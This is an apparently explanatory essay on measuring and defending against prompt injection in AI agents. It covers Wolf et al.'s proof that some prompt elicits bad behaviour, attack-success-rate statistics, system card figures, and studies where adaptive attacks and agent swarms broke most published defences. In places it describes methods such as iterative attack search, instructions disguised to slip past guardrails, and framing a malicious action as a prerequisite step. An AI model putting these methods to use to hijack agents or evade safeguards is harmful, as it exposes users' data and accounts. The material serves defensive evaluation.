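The most direct reply to Rescorla was *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter's study of one such well-examined program. They pointed out that Rescorla's database didn't reliably record when a flaw had first entered the software. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, and dated each flaw by hand from its old source code. The study covered seven and a half years and 140 flaws, 62% of which had been there from the start of that period.

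Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how the number of remaining flaws might shrink. Only one fitted the data acceptably, and it implied that researchers had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end of the period. But half of the flaws they found took at least 2.6 years to find.

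Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because it was a favourable case. If even its developers couldn't deplete their flaws, nobody else was likely to. But they couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so a fall in reports could mean that few flaws remained or that researchers had lost interest. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general rise or fall in security bugs over time across many projects, although individual projects could show a strong trend in either direction.

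Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, up to 2020. They concluded that both had become more secure, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, reports that Firefox's developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in a single evaluation using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Some may have been in code written after 2020, but such a large number suggests that a decline in reports partly reflects what researchers' tools can find.

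Mozilla is nonetheless optimistic. It writes in its post that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Schneier (2026) agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

Mozilla's reason for optimism doesn't carry over to language models. Firefox has a modular design that lets people reason about whether each part is correct, though Mozilla warns that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand. Nobody designed the inside of a language model that way. Engineers also can't work through the possible attacks one at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 to the power of 100, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible emails that are 100 tokens long. Nearly all are gibberish, but if only a minute fraction would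 hijack an agent, attackers would still never run out. The harness is ordinary software, though, and its faults may be finite, like Firefox's.

### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of the claim that another prompt will always work. They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness, and treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved (P₊) and one badly behaved (P₋):

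P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved source before any prompt. Safety training may make it tiny, but a model's output depends on the preceding text, so a prompt changes the weights. If the prompt resembles something the bad source would produce, the continuation is more likely to come from that source too. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by about e^β, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart. With enough of these sentences, the bad source dominates the output.

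Suppose the bad source's average score is never above some negative number γ. Wolf and colleagues proved that, for any margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about:

n = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

The logarithm of 1/α grows very slowly as α shrinks, so safety training gains little by making the bad source rarer. In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, a bad source with a weight of one in 66 million takes over within five sentences. Making it some 160,000 times rarer, at about one in ten trillion, raises the limit only to seven.

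Wolf and colleagues also tested this. They trained a copy of a Llama chat model to be disagreeable, sampled text from the copy, and fed that text to the original. After about three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Their estimate of β was five times higher for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

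The theorem is a little narrower than the summary people sometimes give, that a prompt can elicit any behaviour with a non-zero probability. The proof requires a bad source that behaves badly after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good source however long the prompt gets. It also assumes that the model doesn't change while in use and that every sentence has a definite score. Nobody can take a real model apart to check for two such sources, so Wolf and colleagues used a retrained copy as a stand-in. The result concerns only the next sentence the model writes, whereas a successful attack on an agent requires a harmful tool call that gets past the harness.

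Most importantly for the argument about futility, the theorem gives the length of a successful prompt, not how much work it takes to find one. Adding a digit to a combination lock means one more digit to enter but ten times as many combinations to try. Attackers usually do better than blind guessing because they can learn from the model's responses, and anyone with an openly available model can retrain a copy, as Wolf and colleagues did. Finding a successful prompt could take much more work against a closed model with filters and usage limits.

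Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* reports a later proof that guardrails, smaller models that screen the text going into a larger one, will always be vulnerable. An attacker can disguise an instruction so that the larger model can decode it but the smaller one can't. A guardrail as capable as the main model would avoid this problem but make every request slower and more expensive. The post recommends treating guardrails as a safety net for known attacks, as web developers treat the firewalls that screen requests to a website.

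### What it costs to find another prompt

Proofs that a perfect defence is impossible don't make research pointless, because perfection isn't the aim. OpenAI's stated goal is to keep raising the cost of exploitation. Browser makers took a similar approach for years. According to Mozilla, the industry had quietly accepted that it couldn't eliminate attacks, and tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

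A report can make an attacker need many more tries or hardly any more, depending on what the vendor fixes. Suppose an attacker has a million candidate emails, of which 10,000 would hijack an agent, and tries them at random. Each try has a 1% chance of success, so the attacker needs 1/0.01 = 100 tries on average. If a researcher reports one of the working emails and the vendor blocks only that email, the average rises to 100.01 tries. But if 9,000 of the working emails rely on the same trick and the vendor finds a way to defeat it, only 1,000 working emails remain and the average rises to 1,000 tries.

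Extra tries also give the vendor more chances to notice. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it early. If the vendor detects the attacker on 1% of tries, the chance that a success comes before detection is p/(p + 0.01), where p is now the chance of success on each try:

| What the vendor removes | Emails that still work | Average tries needed | Chance of success before detection |
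|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| One email | 9,999 | 100.01 | 50% |
| The trick behind 9,000 emails | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

This result is weaker in practice because real attackers don't choose at random. Once they find a trick that still works, they will concentrate on it and their success rate will recover. They also pay for the search only once. If a try costs one cent and nobody is watching, 1,000 tries cost ten dollars, and the attacker can then send the email that worked to as many people as they like. A tenfold increase is therefore worth much more when tries are slow, expensive or easy to detect.

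Reuse is also the only case where blocking a single email helps. If an attacker is already sending the same text to thousands of people, a block protects everyone who hasn't yet received it, just as blocking a known malware hash does. It won't stop a different attacker, or the same attacker once they've spent a few minutes rewording the email.

The example assumes that most working prompts share a trick and that the vendor can defeat it. If the 10,000 emails worked for 10,000 unrelated reasons, Bargury's objection to blocking single prompts would also apply to training against them. OpenAI is betting that attacks fall into classes, and whether the resulting fixes last has to be tested by experiment. A researcher who reports one of the 9,000 emails will help the vendor much more by identifying its trick and showing that other emails that use the same trick also work.

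## What does an attack success rate measure?

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack reaches its goal. Vendors usually use it to show that a fix has made an agent harder to attack. Two people can run the same test correctly and report very different rates if one counts attempts and the other counts scenarios.

Suppose five testers attack an email agent in ten scenarios. In each scenario, a user asks for something harmless while a planted message contains a harmful instruction. Each tester gets four tries per scenario, which makes 200 attempts. Twelve attempts succeed, ten in one scenario and one each in two others. Four of the five testers succeed at least once. The attack success rate (ASR) is 6% if we count successful attempts, but 30% if we count scenarios with at least one success and 80% if we count testers the same way.

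All three figures are correct. The 6% helps estimate how many of a thousand similar emails would work. A designer can use the 30% to judge how much of the product is exposed. The 80% suggests that someone who spends an afternoon attacking this agent will probably have some success.

The rate also depends on the attacker, so it does not describe the target model alone. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, on a set of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. The humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

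### Ten tries at a mixed set of scenarios

Attackers can often try again, so testers also report ASR at k, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 10%, ten tries give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

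Putting the average rate from a published test into this formula gives the wrong answer when some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of tries in half the scenarios and never succeeds in the other half. The average is still 10%, so the formula still gives 65% after ten tries. But ten tries are enough in only 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the vulnerable half and in none of the resistant half, so the true ASR at 10 is about 45%. After a thousand tries, the formula gives practically 100%, while the true figure is 50%.

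The error is always in this direction. When some scenarios are easier than others, many of the later successes come in scenarios where an attack has already succeeded, so they don't add to the count. A tester can't tell from a single average whether an agent is slightly weak everywhere or very weak in a few places, and the two would need different repairs.

In January 2025, the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, showed the effect on a real agent in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office mailbox and a bank. AgentDojo normally gives each attack one attempt. On five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI attempted each attack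 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

If every scenario had carried the same independent 57% risk on each attempt, fewer than one in a billion would have survived 25 attempts. About a fifth survived (weighting the five tasks equally), so the risk must have varied widely between scenarios. CAISI concluded that a single attempt can understate the danger when an attacker can easily repeat an attack. Because a calculation that assumes equal, independent risk would have overstated the danger, the only safe way to measure it is to run the repeated attempts and count how many scenarios survive.

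Testers who have already stored a batch of runs can get more out of them. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses an exact calculation. If M stored attempts at one scenario include s successes, the probability that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one success is:

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 successes in 20 stored attempts, five chosen at random include at least one success 45% of the time. The tester calculates this separately for each scenario and then averages the results, which avoids the error above. The tester can also report the expected position of the first success when the attempts are in random order. This is (M + 1)/(s + 1), which is 7 in this example.

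The calculation describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. If the attacker sends identical text to a model that always returns the same answer, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that the variation has to come from randomness in the attack, the target or the target's defences. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments. This check catches exact repetition, but a hundred differently worded refusals would pass it.

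### Goals and judges

CAISI's five malicious tasks varied widely in severity. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Two others were to download and run a malicious program, and to send a stranger the user's two-factor login code. The last two were to send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete them and demand a ransom.

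The success rates varied widely around the 57% average. The malicious program had a high success rate and would be among the most damaging attacks, because it could help an attacker carry out others. The theft of files succeeded much less often, but CAISI warns that this is not a reason to ignore it. A tester could raise the average by adding harmless emails to the test, or lower it by adding elaborate thefts, without changing the agent.

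Success is also harder to define when the malicious task is long. CAISI counts a hijacking as successful if the agent completes the malicious task. Under a literal reading of that definition, an agent that sent five private files to a stranger but stopped before writing the ransom note would count as having resisted, though the user would disagree.

A person or program also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives the example of a malicious email, where the attack succeeds if the agent obeys the email and discloses sensitive information, and fails if the agent only provides the summary the user asked for. Under this rule, an attack would fail if the model tried to send the data and the harness blocked it, but someone testing the model by itself would probably record a success. Both rules are reasonable,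 but the reader has to know which one the tester used.

Graders also make mistakes. When the faster version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest seemed to reflect a real decline.

A small error rate in the judge can cause a large error in the reported ASR when a test allows many tries. If an agent never obeys an attacker, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, the reported ASR with one try per scenario is 1%, close to the true 0%. With 200 tries, if the judge's errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A team reporting ASR at a high k therefore has to check at least a sample of its apparent successes by hand. Selvi's warning about invented replies matters much more with many tries than with one.

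### No successes in 100 tries

A tester who attacks an agent 100 times and never succeeds has not shown that the success rate is zero. An agent with a true rate of 1% would survive 100 independent tries 37% of the time. To find out how high the rate could be, the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be just 5% likely:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

If 100 tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This follows from the "rule of three," which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n tries with no success. At a 3% rate, an attacker who writes to 10,000 agents would have 300 victims. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries with no success, and that rate would still allow ten victims.

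Ordinary results are uncertain too. Ten successes in 100 tries give an ASR of 10%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval from about 5.5% to 17.4%. A second agent with an ASR of 15% on 100 tries might be no more vulnerable than the first.

These limits assume independent tries, but the tries in agent tests often aren't independent. A hundred tries might consist of ten scenarios repeated ten times each, which gives much more information about those ten scenarios than about any others. If the ten are a random sample of everything the agent might meet and the attack never succeeds in any of them, up to 26% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. A tester with a fixed budget who wants to know how widespread a weakness is should therefore usually add scenarios before adding repetitions.

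A confidence interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that another attacker would have written a better email. GPT-Red's lead over the human testers was far larger than any of the intervals here.

### Predicting 10,000 tries from 1,000

High values of k are expensive to test, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate. Much of this work started with *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024). A best-of-N attack makes the same harmful request N times, with small random changes to the characters, and keeps the first answer that gets past the model's safeguards. The attacker needs to know nothing about how the model works inside. Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR across a set of requests followed a regular curve on many models, for different kinds of input:

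−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a researcher can measure the beginning of the line and extend it. Hughes and colleagues used this to forecast the attack's performance from a tenth of the samples.

If an attack has succeeded on 20% of requests after 100 tries and on 40% after 1,000, this curve predicts about 59% after 10,000. The rate would grow faster if every request had the same chance of success. By the earlier formula, 20% after 100 tries would then imply 89% after 1,000.

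Growth is again slow because requests differ. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier works showing that averaging over many unequal success rates produces a power law, or something close to one. For example, suppose the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The share of requests still unbroken after k tries is then 1/(k + 1), which is a tenth after nine tries and a hundredth after 99. Each tenfold increase in the number of tries cuts that share about tenfold, which is a power law, even though the tries at any one request are independent and follow the ordinary formula.

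*Escaping Alignment* partly disputes the original finding, because its measurements did not follow a clean power law. It also examines a 2026 claim that the curve becomes exponential once N is large enough, and finds that the change is consistent with the limited size of the test sets. This makes sense because harder requests slow the curve, and any finite set has a hardest one. Once only that request is left, the chance that every try has failed shrinks by the same factor with each new try.

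Later methods therefore start from the spread of success rates. *Escaping Alignment* describes one that assumes a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 that includes the even spread above. The method extrapolates from 100 samples to 1,000.

Any such forecast depends on the requests that almost never succeed, and a short test gives the least information about those. After 100 tries, a request with a one in 10,000 chance of success looks the same as one with no chance, but over 10,000 tries it will probably succeed at least once. The forecast therefore relies on an assumed shape for the distribution of success rates, which these studies base on jailbreaks of models. It is not known whether that shape also fits planted emails and a harness that blocks some actions outright. A hard block would create scenarios with a success rate of exactly zero, so the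 curve would level off below 100%.

Vendors face a related problem even without deliberate attacks. A model that behaves well in a trial of a few thousand requests may still misbehave when it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate some of these chances even when they are far too small to show up in ordinary testing.

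The risk at scale comes mostly from the worst queries, so Jones and colleagues concentrate on the highest probabilities in the sample. They fit an extreme-value distribution to estimate the highest probability among many more queries, much as hydrologists estimate a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They suggest that developers could also track the maximum probability during deployment to monitor how close the model is to misbehaving and judge how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

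The method works only if future queries resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage is representative for many kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that they had not checked, among other things, whether the test set captures the extreme tail or how uncertain each forecast is. Assuming that past usage is representative seems a fair starting point for accidental failures, but an attacker's emails are designed to be unlike past usage. The researchers treat deliberately searching for bad queries as a separate approach with its own assumptions.

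### When two rates can be compared

Buyers and researchers mostly want to know whether one agent is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published attack success rates often can't support conclusions about which agent is safer or which attack is stronger. The paper uses jailbreaks as its main example and draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask whether a test score means the same thing for two groups of people.

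Chouldechova and colleagues find that some comparisons are "apples-to-oranges" because the two rates estimate different quantities. Obvious examples are comparing an ASR at 1 with an ASR at 200, or a rate per attempt with a rate per scenario. Other comparisons use measurements with low validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to. The judge that gives a perfectly secure agent an 87% failure rate would be an extreme case. Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval but doesn't fix either problem.

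Two teams could both report an AgentDojo score and have tested different things, because teams can modify the benchmark. CAISI, for example, spent several days improving AgentDojo before its experiments, fixing bugs in the standard scenarios and adding new malicious tasks.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out conditions under which attack success rates can still be compared. If one team runs the same attacks on two agents, with the same number of tries and the same judge, most differences in method cancel out.

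### What the system cards report

AI companies publish many of their injection rates in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives two quite different figures for planted instructions, which OpenAI calls indirect prompt injection. On OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, which builds security tests for AI, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0%.

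The first of those results is a defence rate, so the ASR is 100% minus that figure, or 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported Sol's 96.23% defence rate as a 3.77% ASR.

Gray Swan's attacks must have been harder to resist, because the number of tries does not explain the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. Fifteen independent tries at 0.21% would give at most 3.1%, and less if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Failures fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and also tests them with it, which may explain part of this difference. Gray Swan's figure seems the better guide to how the model would cope with unfamiliar attackers.

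Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separates the results by type of product, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt without the extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% had succeeded without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

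This format is unusually informative because it shows that the same model can be very hard to hijack in one product and easy in another. It also shows that the safeguards helped, but that a persistent attacker was still more likely than not to succeed. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 78.6%, far short of the near-certainty the simple formula would give, so attacks evidently kept failing in some scenarios. If the zero came from 200 independent tries, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

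A short summary can omit the details that make an attack success rate useful. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, highlighted a rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Its summary leaves unclear whether the 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, the model resisted every attack in almost all of them, but if it is a share of attempts, at least one attack could have succeeded in up to 56% of scenarios.

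Google has explained its method more fully than it has publicised its scores. It uses automated attacks that revise a malicious email according to how the agent responds, then measures the ASR on a varied set of cases. Google DeepMind (2025) announced at the release of Gemini 2.5, which has since been replaced, that this testing had helped to "significantly" increase the protection rate. The announcement referred readers to a white paper for Google's wider efforts, but "significantly" can't be compared with a figure such as OpenAI's 8.5%.

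| Model and test | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
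| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% |

A reader can compare Astra with Sol within either of OpenAI's tests. On Gray Swan's attacks, their rates differ by 18.5 percentage points. If the 1,810 attacks were independent, the margin of error on Astra's rate would be little more than one point. Attacks that share a goal are not fully independent, but chance is still unlikely to explain so large a gap. A reader can also fairly compare Opus 4.6's rates on computer use with and without safeguards after the same number of attempts.

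Astra's 8.5% attack success rate can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's 78.6%. The attacker gets 15 tries in the first test and 200 in the second. The attacks and tasks also differ, Astra's figure is for a version with safeguards enabled, and the models came out seven months apart.

Outside tests are the most promising way to rank companies against each other, because the same supplier can attack everyone's models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Astra's result came three months later, on attacks that Gray Swan had collected in the first months of the year. To rank the two, a reader would need to know that both had faced the same attacks, with the same number of tries and equivalent safeguards.

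None of these rates is the probability that a particular user will suffer a break-in, as TechRepublic noted about OpenAI's. That probability also depends on how often attackers target the user and what the agent is allowed to do. An agent with an ASR of 8.5% that reads strangers' email all day may be in more danger than one with an ASR of 50% that reads only its owner's notes.

Even the comparison between Astra and Sol may make Astra, the newer model, look more robust than it is. In its section on jailbreaks, OpenAI explains that older models do badly on one fixed set of prompts partly because an automated attacker wrote those prompts to beat earlier models. Gray Swan's collection also predates Astra's release, and an attacker trying to hijack Astra would write new attacks for it.

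## How should a defence be tested against an attacker who adapts?

Gray Swan's collection is an example of a static test, an evaluation that uses a fixed list of known attacks. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and engineers can use them to check quickly whether a new version has become worse at resisting old attacks. They also tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. Its designers have often seen the list, or one much like it, and may have trained the model on similar examples, so a good score can mean only that the model has learned to resist those examples. A static test also doesn't measure how well the defence resists a real attacker, who will write a different email if the first one fails.

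Even switching from one fixed list of attacks to another can greatly change a model's measured failure rate. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) collected 208,095 different attack prompts from people competing to hijack a simulated email assistant. They then replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not taken part, without adapting the attacks to those models. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had failed on fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier benchmarks, which typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from templates. It failed on 32% of the contest attacks. GPT-5 had failed on at most 0.2% of attacks in earlier agent benchmarks, but failed on about 23% of the contest attacks.

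### Propose, score, select, update

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most such attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose several candidate texts, such as different versions of a planted email.
2. Score each one by running it against the defended agent and rating how close it came. An email that the agent ignores scores low. One that gets the agent to call the right tool with the wrong address scores higher.
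3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method of writing new ones, using what the failures revealed, and start again.

Partial scores make the loop much more efficient. An attacker who learned only that each attempt had failed would have little idea what to change, even after a hundred failures against a strong defence.

People can run the loop by hand, and programs can run it in several ways. A gradient method uses the target model's internal numbers to calculate which tokens to swap. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error. A search method uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts based on their scores. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on language models and generally recommend the others.

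*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using 80 combinations of user task and malicious goal from AgentDojo. Against a small open model, a search method succeeded in about 45% of attempts and a gradient method in about 24%. Swapping tokens at random worked roughly as well as following the gradients. The more successful method requires only sending text and reading the replies, so keeping a model's internals secret gives less protection than a vendor might hope.

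### Twelve defences, most of them broken

In an October 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences from recent research and industry. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

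Three of the twelve defences work by changing the prompt, and two of those target prompt injection. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but a search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the malicious action appears to be part of fulfilling the request.

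Training models to resist attacks worked no better. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks. Three missed more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of harmless mail.

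MELON, another of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time on the same outside text, with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON reports an attack. A search attack that used no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because it found by chance texts that triggered the attacker's tool call only when the real request was present. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a full description of the defence, it began designing texts to work this way, and the success rate rose to 95%.

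The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the search attack succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people were competing against one automated method. In OpenAI's later comparison, GPT-Red did far better than human testers, which suggests that automated attackers have since improved a great deal.

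Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on the computing power their attacks could use, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They followed the custom in cryptography of assuming that the attacker knows the system and has ample resources. This is the right standard for a researcher who claims to have stopped nearly all attacks. But if prompt injection has no complete fix, a company choosing between two breakable defences also needs to know how much work it takes to break each one.

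### How much work does a defence cause?

The contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues organised gives some idea of how to test a defence against attackers who adapt. It ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, with 839 registered participants. They knew which defences the assistant had, and after each attempt they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether the email had escaped detection, and whether the assistant had then sent the message they wanted.

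Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase achieved the whole goal, which makes the defences sound excellent. Counting teams gives a less comfortable picture. In the scenario where attackers had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, these shares of the teams that tried eventually succeeded:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
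| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for signs of a changed task inside a model | 44% |
| A language model acting as judge | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

Across all the scenarios, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the text classifier and 506 before first beating the judge. The number varied enormously between teams, with a few making thousands of attempts. Still, attackers needed several times as many attempts on average to beat the judge, which would have given a vendor watching for repeated failures many more chances to notice the attack.

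The defences also forced attackers to compromise, because an email that looks innocent enough to pass a detector is often too mild to control the agent. About 19% of the emails that the detectors caught would have made the assistant call the sending tool, but only 4% of those that got past the detectors did.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. After that, no submission beat GPT-4o-mini when every defence was switched on. This is encouraging, but the second phase was shorter and attracted fewer teams, and the organisers made so many changes at once that they can't say which ones helped.

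### Sixteen agents with a shared whiteboard

By the autumn of 2026, the best models resisted most published attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether prompt injection was still a problem for these models. They generated 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was unrelated to the user's. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health tracker. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted.

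The attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 candidate texts per scenario, for a total of up to 320 queries. The agents could see a leaderboard of the best candidates so far and leave notes for one another on a whiteboard. Each team began with a suggested strategy from a list that the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model.

With Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study, running the swarm, the targets resisted in these shares of scenarios:

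| Target model | After 150 queries | After up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

The swarm had broken 13 of Argon's scenarios after 150 queries and 34 by the end. If every query had the same independent chance of success, the final count would have been about 26. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could partly be chance, but we would expect it if the agents' later attempts were better than their early ones.

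The choice of attacker mattered as much as the number of queries. In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models never hijacked Argon within 150 queries. In a separate set of runs, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two openly available Chinese models, each hijacked it in about 3% of scenarios. A vendor that tested only with the weaker Gemini models could have reported a perfect score for Argon, even though a stronger attacker hijacked it in a third of scenarios.

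An attacker that remembers what worked is even more dangerous. Most of the experiments kept the list of strategies fixed. When Kurakin and colleagues instead started with an empty list and let Argon add to it after each success, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 queries in 5% of scenarios, down from 34%. They did not publish the same comparison with Argon as the target, so the 66% could well overstate Argon's resistance.

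In other respects, the results may exaggerate the danger. The researchers chose harmless goals so they could measure whether a model obeys a stranger separately from whether it recognises a harmful request. A model that will log someone's heart rate might still refuse to send their savings abroad. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine harmless steps to do harm. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they make a ransomware attack.

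The researchers also switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and the other defences outside the model, so the figures describe the models alone, without the protection a finished product would have. The hijack rate was much lower in a smaller experiment that kept the outside defences on, used AgentDojo's malicious goals and allowed 25 queries. In that experiment, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%), compared with about 89% on the harmless goals with 150 queries and no outside defences. The defences and the choice of goals may explain part of the gap, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which change made the difference.

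### Rules that the model can't overrule

All twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* depended at some point on how a model responded to the attacker's text. Christodorescu and colleagues and David C had recommended putting limits in the surrounding software instead. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a system, which checks every tool call against a set of rules.

Suppose a user asks for an out-of-office reply, as in OpenAI's demonstration. Before the agent reads any mail, a language model uses the request to write rules for the job, which might allow the agent to read recent messages and set an automatic reply. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the rules, including details such as the recipient's address, and blocks any call they don't allow. A planted email could still persuade the agent to try to write to the chief executive, but the message wouldn't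 be sent. The agent would get an error and could carry on with the real job.

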